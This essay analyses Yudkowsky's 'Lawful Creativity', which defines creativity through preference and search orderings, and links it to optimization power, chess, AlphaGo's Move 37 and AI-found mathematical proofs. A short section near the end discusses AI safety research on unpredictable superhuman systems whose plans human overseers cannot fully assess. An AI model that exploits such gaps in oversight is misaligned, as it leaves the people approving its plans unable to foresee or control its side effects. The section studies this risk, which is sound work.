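# "Lawful Creativity": Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that creativity is a form of optimization

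## What the post argues

"Lawful Creativity" is a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence. He published it on 8 November 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a multi-author blog about errors in human reasoning. It is part of a series on the thesis that intelligence is, in the words of the LessWrong Wiki's *Lawful intelligence*, "a manifestation of Order rather than Chaos". Yudkowsky argues that a creative idea may break any rule except the requirement that it be good by some standard.

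Yudkowsky argues that all structure and beauty belong to order, in various forms of regularity, and that chaos contains only noise, like the static on a television screen. He rejects the folk belief that the mind balances order against chaos, with logic belonging to order because it follows rules and creativity belonging to chaos because it breaks them. People who hold this belief conclude that someone could build a logical computer but never a creative one, and that devotees of rationality can never be whole people because art needs some irrationality.

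History seems to support the folk view. The rule was to run away from fire, yet somebody tamed it. Somebody made cheese from spoiled milk. Computers filled whole rooms and ran on vacuum tubes until the transistor was invented. The invention of science changed even the rules of good thinking. Before giving his answer, Yudkowsky asks how anyone could lay down a law for creative people, since any definition of creativity is itself a kind of rule and creative people love to violate rules.

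Yudkowsky's symbol for this rule-breaking is "jumping out of the system", a phrase he takes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter illustrated the idea with a puzzle. The player starts with the string MI and must try to produce MU using four rules for rewriting strings. Someone who only applies the rules can go on forever. Most people eventually jump out of the system by stopping to reason about the rules themselves. They may then notice that MU contains no I, and that the only rules that change the number of I's either double it or subtract three. Starting from one I, the count can never reach zero, so MU can't be produced.

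Hofstadter, whose puzzle Yudkowsky uses, largely agrees with him that creativity isn't chaos. In the same book, Hofstadter held that every creative act has a mechanical explanation, however well hidden, and he spent much of his career looking for such explanations. His 1985 essay collection, *Metamagical Themas*, includes a chapter called "On the Seeming Paradox of Mechanizing Creativity", according to the table of contents on Cut the Knot. A biographical note in the ISEA Archives describes his 1995 book, *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, as a synthesis of twenty years of research into modelling human creativity on computers. The puzzle also fits Yudkowsky's argument, since a player who stops following the rules still wants to know whether anyone can make MU, and the jump is worth making because it answers that question.

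### The burning buggy and the quantum event

Yudkowsky argues that breaking a rule, even a very well established one, is not enough to make an idea creative. His example is the rule against lighting fires inside vehicles. Anyone would expect a horse-drawn buggy to burn if someone unhitched the horses, loaded it with flammable liquid and set the liquid alight. The internal combustion engine breaks this rule, and it gets passengers where they are going faster than before. If the buggy exploded instead, the inventor would have broken the same rule, but more experienced engineers would cite the explosion as a reason to use horses, and nobody would admire the result.

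Perhaps what matters is unexpectedness as such. Yudkowsky's second example is meant to rule that out. A physicist sets up an experiment in which a quantum event has one chance in a million of producing a visible result, and it happens. This is a great surprise, and information theory, the mathematics of messages, has a measure for it. The surprisal of an event with probability *p* is

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

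in bits. A coin that lands heads carries 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another. For the quantum event, −log₂(1/1,000,000) comes to about 19.9, or 20 bits in round numbers. That is also roughly the length of message an efficient code needs to report it, since such codes keep their short messages for common events. Twenty coin flips do the same job. Any particular sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, which is exactly 20 bits, so everyone who flips a coin twenty times witnesses a million-to-one event. Nobody finds the sequence creative.

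Yudkowsky's definition requires a creative idea to be good, which excludes both the explosion and the coin flips. He calls an idea a creative surprise if it "ranks high in your preference ordering but low in your search ordering". A preference ordering ranks possible outcomes from worst to best, and a search ordering is the order in which a given mind would consider possible solutions. The horse-drawn carriage ranks high in preference but comes early in the search, so it isn't a creative surprise. The exploding buggy comes late in the search but ranks low in preference. Before anyone had thought of engines, the motor car would have been a creative surprise, because it was an excellent vehicle that an engineer would have reached only after considering a great many others.

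Yudkowsky connects the definition with bits by imagining an engineer of that period who knows probability theory and writes a code for describing effective vehicles. Horses get a short symbol and flammable fluid gets a long one. The code also includes the generalization that a vehicle has a 99.99% probability of not being on fire. Confirming this takes only −log₂ 0.9999, or about 0.00014 bits. A vehicle that is on fire has a probability of 0.0001 and a surprisal of 13.3 bits. Because a message has a whole number of binary digits, the engineer needs a 14-bit prefix to announce one. When somebody sends him the design of a car, he gets a long message full of useful information. But the fact that the car is on fire is less surprising than the quantum event by more than 6 bits, or a factor of 100 in probability. If improbability were the measure of creativity, the quantum event would count as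 more creative than this part of the car's design.

If the engineer considers the most probable designs first, a design that comes late in the search must have a long code. The 10,000th design cannot have a probability above 1 in 10,000, because each of the 9,999 designs before it is at least as probable, so it carries at least 13.3 bits. But something with a long code can still come early. Every sequence of twenty coin flips carries 20 bits, including the first one a person writes down.

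Through all this, the car still has to go somewhere. Yudkowsky extends the example to telepresence and virtual offices, which do away with the vehicle, and points out that people still want to talk to each other and get work done. However unconventional a solution is, there is still a criterion for whether the outcome is good. Without one, every design would be as good as every other and the word "solution" would have no meaning. His answer to the challenge about laws is that someone who broke this last rule would produce something that was good by no standard, and nobody would have grounds for calling it creative. He then applies the same reasoning to modern art and to changes in a person's goals.

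The law is stated so generally that it is close to true by definition, which is the main reason it is hard to break. It is still useful for showing what people miss when they cite the motor car as evidence that creativity is chaos. They notice the broken rule about means but overlook the end, which stayed the same.

### That someone proposed it, and that it worked

In the engineer's story, it is surprising both that anybody proposed a burning vehicle and that the vehicle worked. "Search ordering" refers to the first surprise, which depends on how late a mind considers an idea. But the engineer's 99.99% is an estimate about vehicles that work, and Yudkowsky describes the broken generalization as one about which designs are effective. The difference between the two surprises is hard to see in this example because the car involved both. It would also disappear for a searcher who always tried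 the most promising option next.

Real searchers are less orderly. A chemist might test a shelf of compounds in alphabetical order, expect nothing from the first bottle, and be shocked to find that it cures the disease. Or mathematicians might miss a short proof for decades and be shocked that someone thought of it, though any of them can check in ten minutes that it works. Only the proof is a creative surprise by the wording of Yudkowsky's definition, but the cure is a large surprise too by the engineer's code.

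A formula from psychology keeps the two apart. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, began with the tests that American patent examiners apply to an invention, which must be new, useful and non-obvious, and turned them into quantities:

*C* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

*p* is the probability that a person generates the idea, *u* is the probability that it survives selection, used as a measure of its usefulness, and *v* is the person's prior expectation that it will be useful. Because the factors multiply, the score is zero if any factor is zero. Simonton's examples of ideas that score zero are a wheel reinvented in the 21st century and an aeroplane built of cinder blocks. The table applies the formula to the cases above, with values invented for illustration.

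| Case | *p* | *u* | *v* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-drawn carriage | 0.90 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| Motor car | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Buggy that explodes | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| First bottle on the shelf, which cures | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Short proof, convincing on sight | 0.01 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first three rows fit Yudkowsky's view. Simonton writes that a useful idea with a fairly high *p* stays creative because *C* approaches 1 as *v* approaches 0, but by his own formula *C* can never exceed 1 − *p*, which is 0.1 for the chemist's bottle. The score for the proof looks clearly too low. Simonton could reply that *v* is the expectation before anyone checks, and that the mathematicians expected nothing of a proof they had never considered. That would fix the score but make it unclear what *v* measures for an idea nobody has had. Yudkowsky's wording works better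 for such cases, provided that "search ordering" means only how soon a mind would arrive at the idea.

### What the definition adds to creativity research

Yudkowsky cites no psychologists in the post, though psychologists had long said that creative ideas must be good as well as new. In 2012, Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced the history of the field's standard definition, originality plus effectiveness, and credited Morris Stein with an early version from 1953. As Simonton notes, Jerome Bruner wrote of "effective surprise" in 1962. Yudkowsky's phrase is almost the same.

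Yudkowsky's argument is closest to the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist who requires a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea may be unlikely, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style of thinking in a way that nobody had noticed. Or it may seem impossible for anyone to have thought of. The quantum event is surprising in the first way, and the car, to the engineer with his code, is close to the third. Boden also agrees that surprise is not enough. In *Creativity in a nutshell*, she writes that a random process, like shaking marbles in a bag, may produce a new combination of ideas, but people will value it only if some intelligible path connects them.

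Boden's scheme is richer than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because a search ordering shows only that an idea would come late, not why. An engineer might reach the car late because it lies at the end of a long but ordinary line of improvements, or because he has a rule against fire that keeps him from considering such designs at all. Boden would count those as different kinds of surprise.

Yudkowsky's contribution is mostly a change of form. Both halves of his definition are rankings of possibilities, and neither mentions inspiration, personality or anything else peculiar to human beings. A machine can have a search ordering, which supports his case against the folk view that no orderly process could be creative. The definition also lets him treat creativity as a case of his general account of intelligence as optimization. He argues that people can recognize a creative idea they did not predict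 because they already had the criterion for judging it and can see that the idea meets it.

### The searcher who is never surprised

The sharpest objection came from readers of the post. One commented that a person who keeps being surprised by good ideas low in his search ordering has a bad search ordering, and that creativity would be useless with a correct one. Another argued that if a mind's search ordering matched its preference ordering exactly, then either the problem was very simple or the mind was godlike. A godlike mind would find nothing creative in its own solutions, though they would astonish everyone else. This reader concluded that creativity is having a good search ordering.

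This is right as far as it goes. Simonton likewise accepts that when someone produces an idea because he already knows it will work, *p*, *u* and *v* are all near 1 and the creativity score is near 0. But "a correct search ordering" is a demanding requirement. A third commenter observed sarcastically that optimization is trivial too if one just uses the correct search ordering. To look at the best design first, a mind must already know which design is best, which leaves it nothing to search for. No single ordering is correct for every purpose, either. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other, so an ordering that suits one kind of problem must do worse on others.

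The objection is stronger on the question of whose surprise counts. The word "your" appears twice in the definition, and in the story of the engineer, the man who receives the design is the one surprised. Its inventor may have arrived at it by easy steps. Simonton describes a real case from the California gold mines of the 1870s, where two men independently invented the same water wheel. Hesse saw it as a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device and did not bother to apply for a patent. Pelton started from somewhere else and owed his key insight to an accident with splashing water, so only he had a creative surprise, even though the wheels were identical and equally useful.

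In *Computer models of creativity*, Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, whether or not others had it before, and H-creative if it is new in human history. Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require an idea to be new in history, so a child who works out for herself a trick that every carpenter knows can have a creative surprise as good as Pelton's.

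The commenters have shown that whether an idea is a creative surprise depends on who is searching. Creative ability is different, and their formula describes it fairly well as the capacity to find, early in a search, ideas that rank high by some criterion and that other searchers would find late or never. The godlike mind has enormous creative ability, even though it never has a creative surprise. Yudkowsky has to give up any notion that an idea can be creative independently of somebody's search. His law still holds, because every creative surprise involves a preference ordering in which the idea ranks high.

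### A condition without a method

The argument implies that an idea must meet some criterion to be creative. But meeting one, even unexpectedly, does not guarantee that a creative mind was at work. Suppose the million-to-one quantum event had set off a printer, which by luck produced the blueprint of a better engine. The engineer who found the page would have a creative surprise in Yudkowsky's exact sense, even though no one had done anything creative.

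The condition also doesn't tell anyone how to have a creative idea. In the LessWrong thread *Has anyone written a reductionist theory of creativity*, a reader asked for an explanation of creativity in terms of more basic parts. One reply quoted Yudkowsky's definition and paraphrased it as "that's great; I wouldn't have thought of that". The paraphrase is good, but it describes how a creative idea strikes someone, not what creativity is made of. Someone who tried to use the definition as a method would have to search the ideas they normally consider last, and they usually have a reason for considering those last. The motor car might be among them, but so would many more designs that would fail. To find the car without building them all, they would need a better search ordering, which the definition doesn't supply.

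## Creativity as a case of optimization

Yudkowsky claims that creativity is a kind of successful search, but he wasn't trying to supply a method for having ideas. The claim rests on essays he published in the two weeks before "Lawful Creativity". He introduced the idea of a creative surprise in *Expected Creative Surprises*, on 24 October 2008, with an example from chess.

### The randomized Kasparov

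If Yudkowsky could predict exactly where Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would move, he would be at least as good a player as Kasparov, because he could make the predicted moves himself. Yudkowsky plays about two games a year, so he can't. But he knows that Kasparov is more likely to open by advancing the king's pawn than the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that Kasparov won't walk into an immediate checkmate. He is less sure that Kasparov won't leave a queen open to capture, because the sacrifice might have a purpose he hasn't seen. In principle, he could turn guesses like these into a probability for every legal move in any position.

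Yudkowsky supposes that his forecasts are well calibrated, so that moves to which he gives a 10% probability are played about one time in ten. Someone who knows nothing about chess can also be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37, since exactly one of them will be played. A useful forecast must also separate likely moves from unlikely ones, and Yudkowsky's does so as far as a weak player can.

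Yudkowsky then imagines playing against RYK ("Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov"), a computer that picks each move at random using exactly the probabilities he gave for Kasparov's move in that position. His forecast for RYK is always the same as his forecast for Kasparov, so the two are equally unpredictable to him, and a given move has the same surprisal whichever of them makes it. Yet he would easily beat RYK and lose badly to Kasparov.

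RYK has only Yudkowsky's chess knowledge and uses it less well, because Yudkowsky always plays the best move he sees and RYK plays it only some of the time. Small chances of a blunder also add up over a game. If Yudkowsky gives bad blunders a combined probability of 5% on each turn, RYK has an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Yudkowsky is therefore pleased when RYK makes a move he thought very unlikely, but he worries when Kasparov does, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed.

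Identical forecasts for each move seem to imply that RYK and Kasparov have the same chance of winning. Multiplying the probabilities of successive moves gives the probability of a whole game, and adding up the probabilities of all the games that Black wins gives Black's chance of winning. Yudkowsky answers in a parenthesis that he isn't logically omniscient and has no such distribution over entire games in his head. One can extend this explanation. Among the moves he rates at 1%, some are brilliant and some are terrible, and he can't tell which. RYK plays both sorts at the same rate, while Kasparov plays almost only the brilliant ones, at a rate that still averages 1% over the whole group. The forecast is calibrated for both opponents, but a stronger player watching the games would soon be able to tell RYK from Kasparov.

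This is a better argument than the one about the million-to-one quantum event, because it compares two surprises of exactly the same size in the same game. It doesn't quite show what Yudkowsky first took from it, that intelligence has a peculiar combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. As one reader pointed out, a player who moves entirely at random has that combination too, since his moves are unpredictable but he will predictably lose. The difference is whether the predictable outcome ranks high or low in the player's preference ordering.

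### Counting bits of optimization

Three days later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on that difference. It needs a preference ordering and a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each possible outcome gets. With equal weights, one can simply count:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible designs for a vehicle, all with equal weight, and an engineer finds the 16th best. Sixteen designs are at least as good, including his own. Dividing the total by 16 gives 65,536, whose base-2 logarithm is 16, so he has exerted 16 bits of optimization power. A random choice would do as well once in 65,536 tries. The table compares this with the surprisal for an observer who has no idea which design to expect.

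| Design reached | Optimization power (bits) | Observer's surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 20 |
| 16th best | 16 | 20 |
| 524,288th best, in the middle | 1 | 20 |
| Worst | 0 | 20 |

Someone who picked designs at random would surprise this observer by 20 bits every time but exert about 1.4 bits of optimization power on average.

Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla, whose roughly 10²⁹ atoms could be arranged in a vast number of ways. Almost none of those arrangements would make a vehicle of any kind, so the Corolla is highly optimized. It isn't optimal, because some arrangements would make a faster or safer car.

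By this count a horse-drawn carriage also scores very high, though nobody would find one creative. In the comments under *Optimization*, Yudkowsky remarks that the order in which a mind considers options works rather like a measure, with most of the weight on the options it considers first. He doesn't apply this to creativity, but it is easy to do so. If the weights come from the engineer's own search order, the carriage scores almost nothing, because nearly everything he would think of is at least as good. He would rarely think of anything as good as the motor car, so it scores many bits. A creative surprise is then an outcome with high optimization power relative to a particular searcher's habits.

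In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that "impressiveness" is more complicated than optimization power, and that anyone who treats it as the basic quantity will run into trouble. People give little credit for a solution that their own minds find without effort, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. If they can see a simple program that would produce a thousand solutions, they are impressed by the program rather than by each solution. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress at all, since they were comparing machines with what seemed obvious to a human.

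### What the measure leaves out

Readers objected that the formula doesn't account for effort, whether in trials, time or hardware, so a procedure that tries every possibility and keeps the best one always gets the maximum score. Shane Legg, who had worked on definitions of machine intelligence and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made this objection most forcefully. He argued that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit, and a larger target in a smaller space practically impossible, depending on how the space is laid out. If the space is one smooth hill, a searcher just has to keep going up. Doubling the number of points on the hill adds one bit to the score for reaching the top but hardly any work. On a landscape full of misleading slopes, reaching the same score might take an impractically long time.

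Yudkowsky replied that the optimization power exerted on a problem is distinct from the problem's difficulty, which depends on who is trying to solve it. The Newton-Raphson method for solving equations was once a brilliant innovation and is now routine. A mind far above the human level might find it as easy to write Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, as to compute the Fibonacci sequence, but Deep Blue would still play chess just as well. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published on 28 October, he divides optimization power by the resources used and defines intelligence as optimizing efficiently across many domains. By this standard, natural selection is powerful but very stupid, since it needs millions of real trials. Deep Blue works in only one domain, much as a beaver can build dams but not hives.

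The reply is a better defense of the concept than of the number. Robin Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, objected that dividing by "resources" makes little sense when they are as different as time, memory and materials. Fifteen years later, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviewed several proposals in search of a measure as standard as the bit in information theory, but did not find one. A measure based on rankings gives the second best of three outcomes the same score whether it is nearly perfect or barely better than the worst. A commenter on the review imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but their scores are vastly different. The commenter added that tacos are easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that choosing weights to reflect such facts is nearly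 the whole problem.

For creativity, the source of the weights is easier to identify, because they belong to the person whom the idea surprises. But the objection about effort remains. A computer that finds a good design by checking all million candidates exerts 20 bits of optimization, yet most people would call the process dull even though its result is useful.

### A machine of unknown purpose

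All this presupposes a preference ordering. On 7 November, the day before "Lawful Creativity", Yudkowsky discussed an apparent counterexample in "Recognizing Intelligence". He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a chrome machine with dozens of gears turning in perfect mesh. Its cables carry large currents and turn out to be flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. He has no idea what the machine is for, yet he is sure that something intelligent made it. The puzzle is how he can tell that the machine hits a narrow target without knowing the target.

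Yudkowsky answers that he recognizes solutions to intermediate problems. Gears transmit force and cables carry current, and makers with very different final purposes could want either. Hard metal keeps its shape, which is useful to anyone who will want roughly the same thing tomorrow as today. Supposing that the aliens' goals are this stable is already an assumption, though a weak one. If their goals changed at random every moment, no arrangement of matter would serve them better than any other, and they would be as likely to produce the dust on a desk as the machine. An observer who repeatedly sees aliens making cheesecakes can conclude that they like cheesecake because he already expected some regularity.

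Several readers thought this came close to the old argument that living things, like a watch, must have had a designer. The comparison is only partly fair, because natural selection has also made gears and electrical conductors. The observer recognizes optimization, but needs other knowledge to decide whether a mind was behind it. Another reader objected that the meshing of gears doesn't show that they are well made, since a good bomb flies apart. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because calling the gears well made assumes that somebody wanted them to hold together.

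Hanson raised a more serious worry in a comment on *Optimization*. With enough freedom to invent preferences, one can explain any behaviour as optimizing something. Yudkowsky guards against this by asking whether the supposed goal shortens the description of what happens. Suppose thirty coin flips give a jumbled sequence, and someone suggests that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Stating the wish takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the flips, so it doesn't shorten the description overall. "They like cheesecake" does shorten it, because that brief statement predicts thousands of cakes.

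*Lawful Creativity* adopts this conclusion near its end, where Yudkowsky compares recognizing a creative act with recognizing intelligence, which requires some belief about goals, "however abstract". A visitor can therefore find a foreign ritual mask creative without being able to say what makes such a mask good, but the visitor is still assuming that its maker cared about something, such as symmetry or a frightening face, and would have rejected most other pieces of carved wood.

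### Move 37

DeepMind's program AlphaGo provided a nearly perfect example in March 2016, when it played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where Go players strongly favoured the third or fourth. Commentators wondered whether the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. David Silver, who led the project, found in the program's figures that it had estimated the chance of a human playing there at 1 in 10,000. That is a surprisal of 13.3 bits, the same as for the burning vehicle in Yudkowsky's story.

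AlphaGo used something very like the two orderings in the definition. One neural network, trained on a large collection of human games, gave every legal move a probability, which the program used to decide which moves to examine first. The program then looked ahead, using a second network and quick simulated games to estimate how often each sequence of moves would lead to a win. Move 37 ranked very low in probability but highest in estimated chance of winning. A program that only sampled moves from the first network, as RYK samples from Yudkowsky's forecast, would also play such a move about once in 10,000 tries, but it would play equally improbable blunders just as often.

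The move also shows why the choice of weights matters. About 325 points on the board were empty. If all of them have equal weight and the move was the best, it represents log₂ 325, or 8.3 bits, of optimization power. Even the most obvious move would have the same score if it were the best. If each point is instead weighted by the probability that a human would play there, the move's score rises to 13.3 bits.

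Two games later, Lee played move 78, which AlphaGo had also given a chance of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo then played badly and lost the game, its only loss of the match.

### Open problems in mathematics

In Go, the rules fix both the criterion and the possible moves. Mathematics has an equally strict criterion, since a proof is either valid or not, but nobody can list the ideas that might go into one. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem, found by an internal version of its model Claude. The problem concerns linear operators, which are rules for moving the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator carries some line into itself, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras explains in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*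 (2026). Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on it carries some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

The answer is no, because Claude built an operator from stacked blocks of small shifts that leaves no such subspace in place. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Go Check Yourself, an independent group, rebuilt the formal proof and that three separate proof checkers accepted it.

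There is good evidence that this idea came late in the order in which humans search, because at least two people who knew the problem well were trying to prove the wrong answer in 2023. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no invariant subspace on Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces that has lengths but not necessarily angles. Yet Go Check Yourself notes that in 2023 Enflo himself and Charles Neville each released a paper claiming that every operator on a Hilbert space does have an invariant subspace.

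An idea can also be surprising because of where it is used. In October 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to more than a hundred open problems, and Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses. Roman Sauer recognized one of his own tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field, in the solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions "deeply creative" even though he already knew the trick.

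### Mechanizable and explicable

The folk view that Yudkowsky attacks makes two claims about creativity, that nobody can build a machine that has it and that nobody can understand it. A task is mechanizable if a machine can do it, and explicable if someone can say how it is done. The results above are strong evidence that creativity is mechanizable, but much weaker evidence that it is explicable.

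Given enough time, Deep Blue's programmers could have explained any of its moves by pointing to rules they had written. AlphaGo's engineers can explain how it reads ahead and how they trained it, but its judgement of a position is spread over millions of numbers set during training. No engineer wrote a rule favouring stones on the fifth line.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case. Many mathematicians considered this 1859 conjecture, about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, the most important open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step,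 and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers exceeded 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", so people know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why.

The counterexample in Hilbert space is easier to follow, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a walkthrough of the construction within days. The walkthrough explains why the operator works but not how Claude came to think of it, just as a student can understand a proof completely without knowing how to find the next one.

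In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann expected, up from 41.6%, by combining results already in the literature. The search took two sessions and 31 million tokens, or fragments of text, and Anthropic published Claude's own account of how it reached the result. Such an account may be very useful to a mathematician, but it isn't a record of what happened in the network. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside an earlier Claude model in 2025, they found that it added two numbers by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

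None of this counts against Yudkowsky's law, which would hold even if nobody ever understood a creative mind. It does limit what he can claim from the success of trained networks. These networks show that an orderly physical process can produce creative surprises, but Hofstadter also wanted to see the mechanism.

### Known goals and unforeseen actions

AI safety researchers have used the chess example as a warning. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses a sentence from it as an epigraph and argues that people can't consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its final goals. Because Yudkowsky knows that Kasparov wants to win, he can predict how the game will end, but not which of his own pieces he will lose along the way. Outside chess, people care about what they lose while the system pursues its goal.

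Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. This depends on the domain. A novice can't imagine everything that a strong chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can't surprise people, because they can play perfectly too. An agent can also be uncontainable without being cleverer than people if it searches in places where they don't look. Yudkowsky interprets most anecdotes about algorithms that did something unexpected in this way.

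In the strong form, the agent knows facts that people don't, and they couldn't recognize its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but he wouldn't recognize a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool the house until someone switched the machine on. The engineer who received the design of a motor car could at least see that it would work. A person who has to approve an AI system's plans before it acts may be in the position of the man with the drawing. She may know exactly what outcome the system is steering towards and still be unable to tell from the plan what else it will do along the way.

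## Does creativity depend on randomness?

Yudkowsky's two orderings give chance no special role, but some founders of artificial intelligence suspected that it had one. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that the difference between creative thinking and merely competent thinking lies in injecting some randomness. They called the conjecture "fairly attractive and yet clearly incomplete", and added that intuition must guide the randomness to make it efficient. On this view, a hunch is controlled randomness in otherwise orderly thinking.

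This conjecture is very different from the folk belief that creativity belongs to chaos. The same proposal assumes that a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and one of its four signatories was Claude Shannon, whose information theory supplies the measure of surprisal. Yudkowsky can't dismiss the conjecture on the grounds that pure noise is worthless, because its proposers already agreed that it is.

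Computing has since given them some indirect support. A randomized algorithm, which makes some of its choices by chance, is often the best method programmers have. Quicksort, for example, sorts a list by picking one item, separating the smaller items from the larger ones, and repeating the process on each part. If it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, it splits off one item at a time and needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. If it picks at random, it needs about 25 million on average, whatever order the list was in. Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an average by sampling random points, is also hard to replace. A grid with 10 points along each of 20 dimensions has 10²⁰ points, far too many to check, but the typical error of a random sample is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, however many dimensions there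 are.

### The cards and the lock

In the days after "Lawful Creativity", Yudkowsky published a run of posts arguing that noise has no power of its own. In *Lawful Uncertainty* he retells an experiment on guessing cards, which he takes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Of the cards, 70% are blue and 30% red, in random order. Someone who always guesses blue is right 70% of the time. Most people instead guess blue about as often as blue comes up, and if they match the frequencies exactly they are right only 58% of the time:

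(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

People who earned a nickel for each correct guess still chose the more common colour only 76% of the time over a thousand trials, so they could expect to get about 60% of their guesses right. Yudkowsky writes that a random key doesn't open a random lock just because both are random. He doesn't blame the subjects for looking for a pattern, but they could have tested their hunches in their heads while betting on the more common colour every time.

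The distinction between having a hunch and betting on it is useful for creativity too. An inventor loses little by considering wild ideas and can still build only the most promising one. The experiment shows that randomizing the final choice is a mistake when one option is known to be better. It doesn't show whether randomness helps to produce the options, which is the role it would have under the Dartmouth conjecture.

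Yudkowsky takes up that question in *Worse Than Random* with the example of a pushbutton lock. Its combination has four numbers, each with 20 possible values, so there are 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations. A foolish program keeps entering 0-0-0-0 even though the lock hasn't opened. Trying a random combination each time is a vast improvement, and opens the lock after 160,000 tries on average. But a program that goes through the combinations in order needs only about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. The random program has a 37% chance of still being locked out after 160,000 tries, because it sometimes repeats combinations that have already failed.

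A shuffled list with no repeats would also take about 80,000 tries. The gain therefore comes from not repeating failed combinations, and the order of the tries doesn't matter. If the lock changed its combination at random every second, even the foolish program would do as well as the others. Randomizing helps with the ordinary lock only because the original method ignored the programmer's knowledge that a combination that has failed once will fail again. Yudkowsky concludes that noise improves a method only where some step was doing worse than chance, and that anyone who notices this can usually use the same knowledge to design something better than the random version.

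He applies this to hill-climbing, a search that moves from a solution to a better one nearby. Hill-climbing programs often choose the next step at random, using a formula that might give one neighbouring solution an 80% probability and another 10%. When the program works badly, the programmer changes the formula rather than looking for a better source of randomness. Most programs use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure whose output has no obvious pattern, because it works just as well as true randomness.

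For the same reason, Yudkowsky attributes the power of natural selection to selection, not mutation. One reader replied sarcastically that the power of the internal combustion engine comes from the fuel. The reader has a point, because selection needs variants to select from. But the variants needn't be random. Some hill-climbing programs systematically generate every neighbour of a solution. Blind sampling is also a slow way to find good variants. By Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, it needs about 4,096 tries to reach just 12 bits.

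### A proof that seems to favour noise

On 12 November 2008, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Yudkowsky addressed a case where mathematicians appeared to have proved him wrong. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from *n* experts, each of whom starts with a weight of 1. It predicts the answer with the greater total weight, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the halving removes at least a quarter of the total. After *M* mistakes the total is at most *n*(3/4)^*M*. If the best expert has made *m* mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)^*m*, and the total can't be less than this. Therefore (1/2)^*m* ≤ *n*(3/4)^*M*, and solving for *M* gives

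*M* ≤ 2.41(*m* + log₂ *n*)

The randomized version treats the weights as probabilities. If three quarters of the weight is on yes, it predicts yes 75% of the time. This looks like the error of the people who guessed red, yet the guarantee is better:

expected *M* ≤ 1.39*m* + 2 ln *n*

If the best of 16 experts is wrong 10 times, the deterministic algorithm makes at most 33 mistakes, and the randomized one makes at most 19.4 on average.

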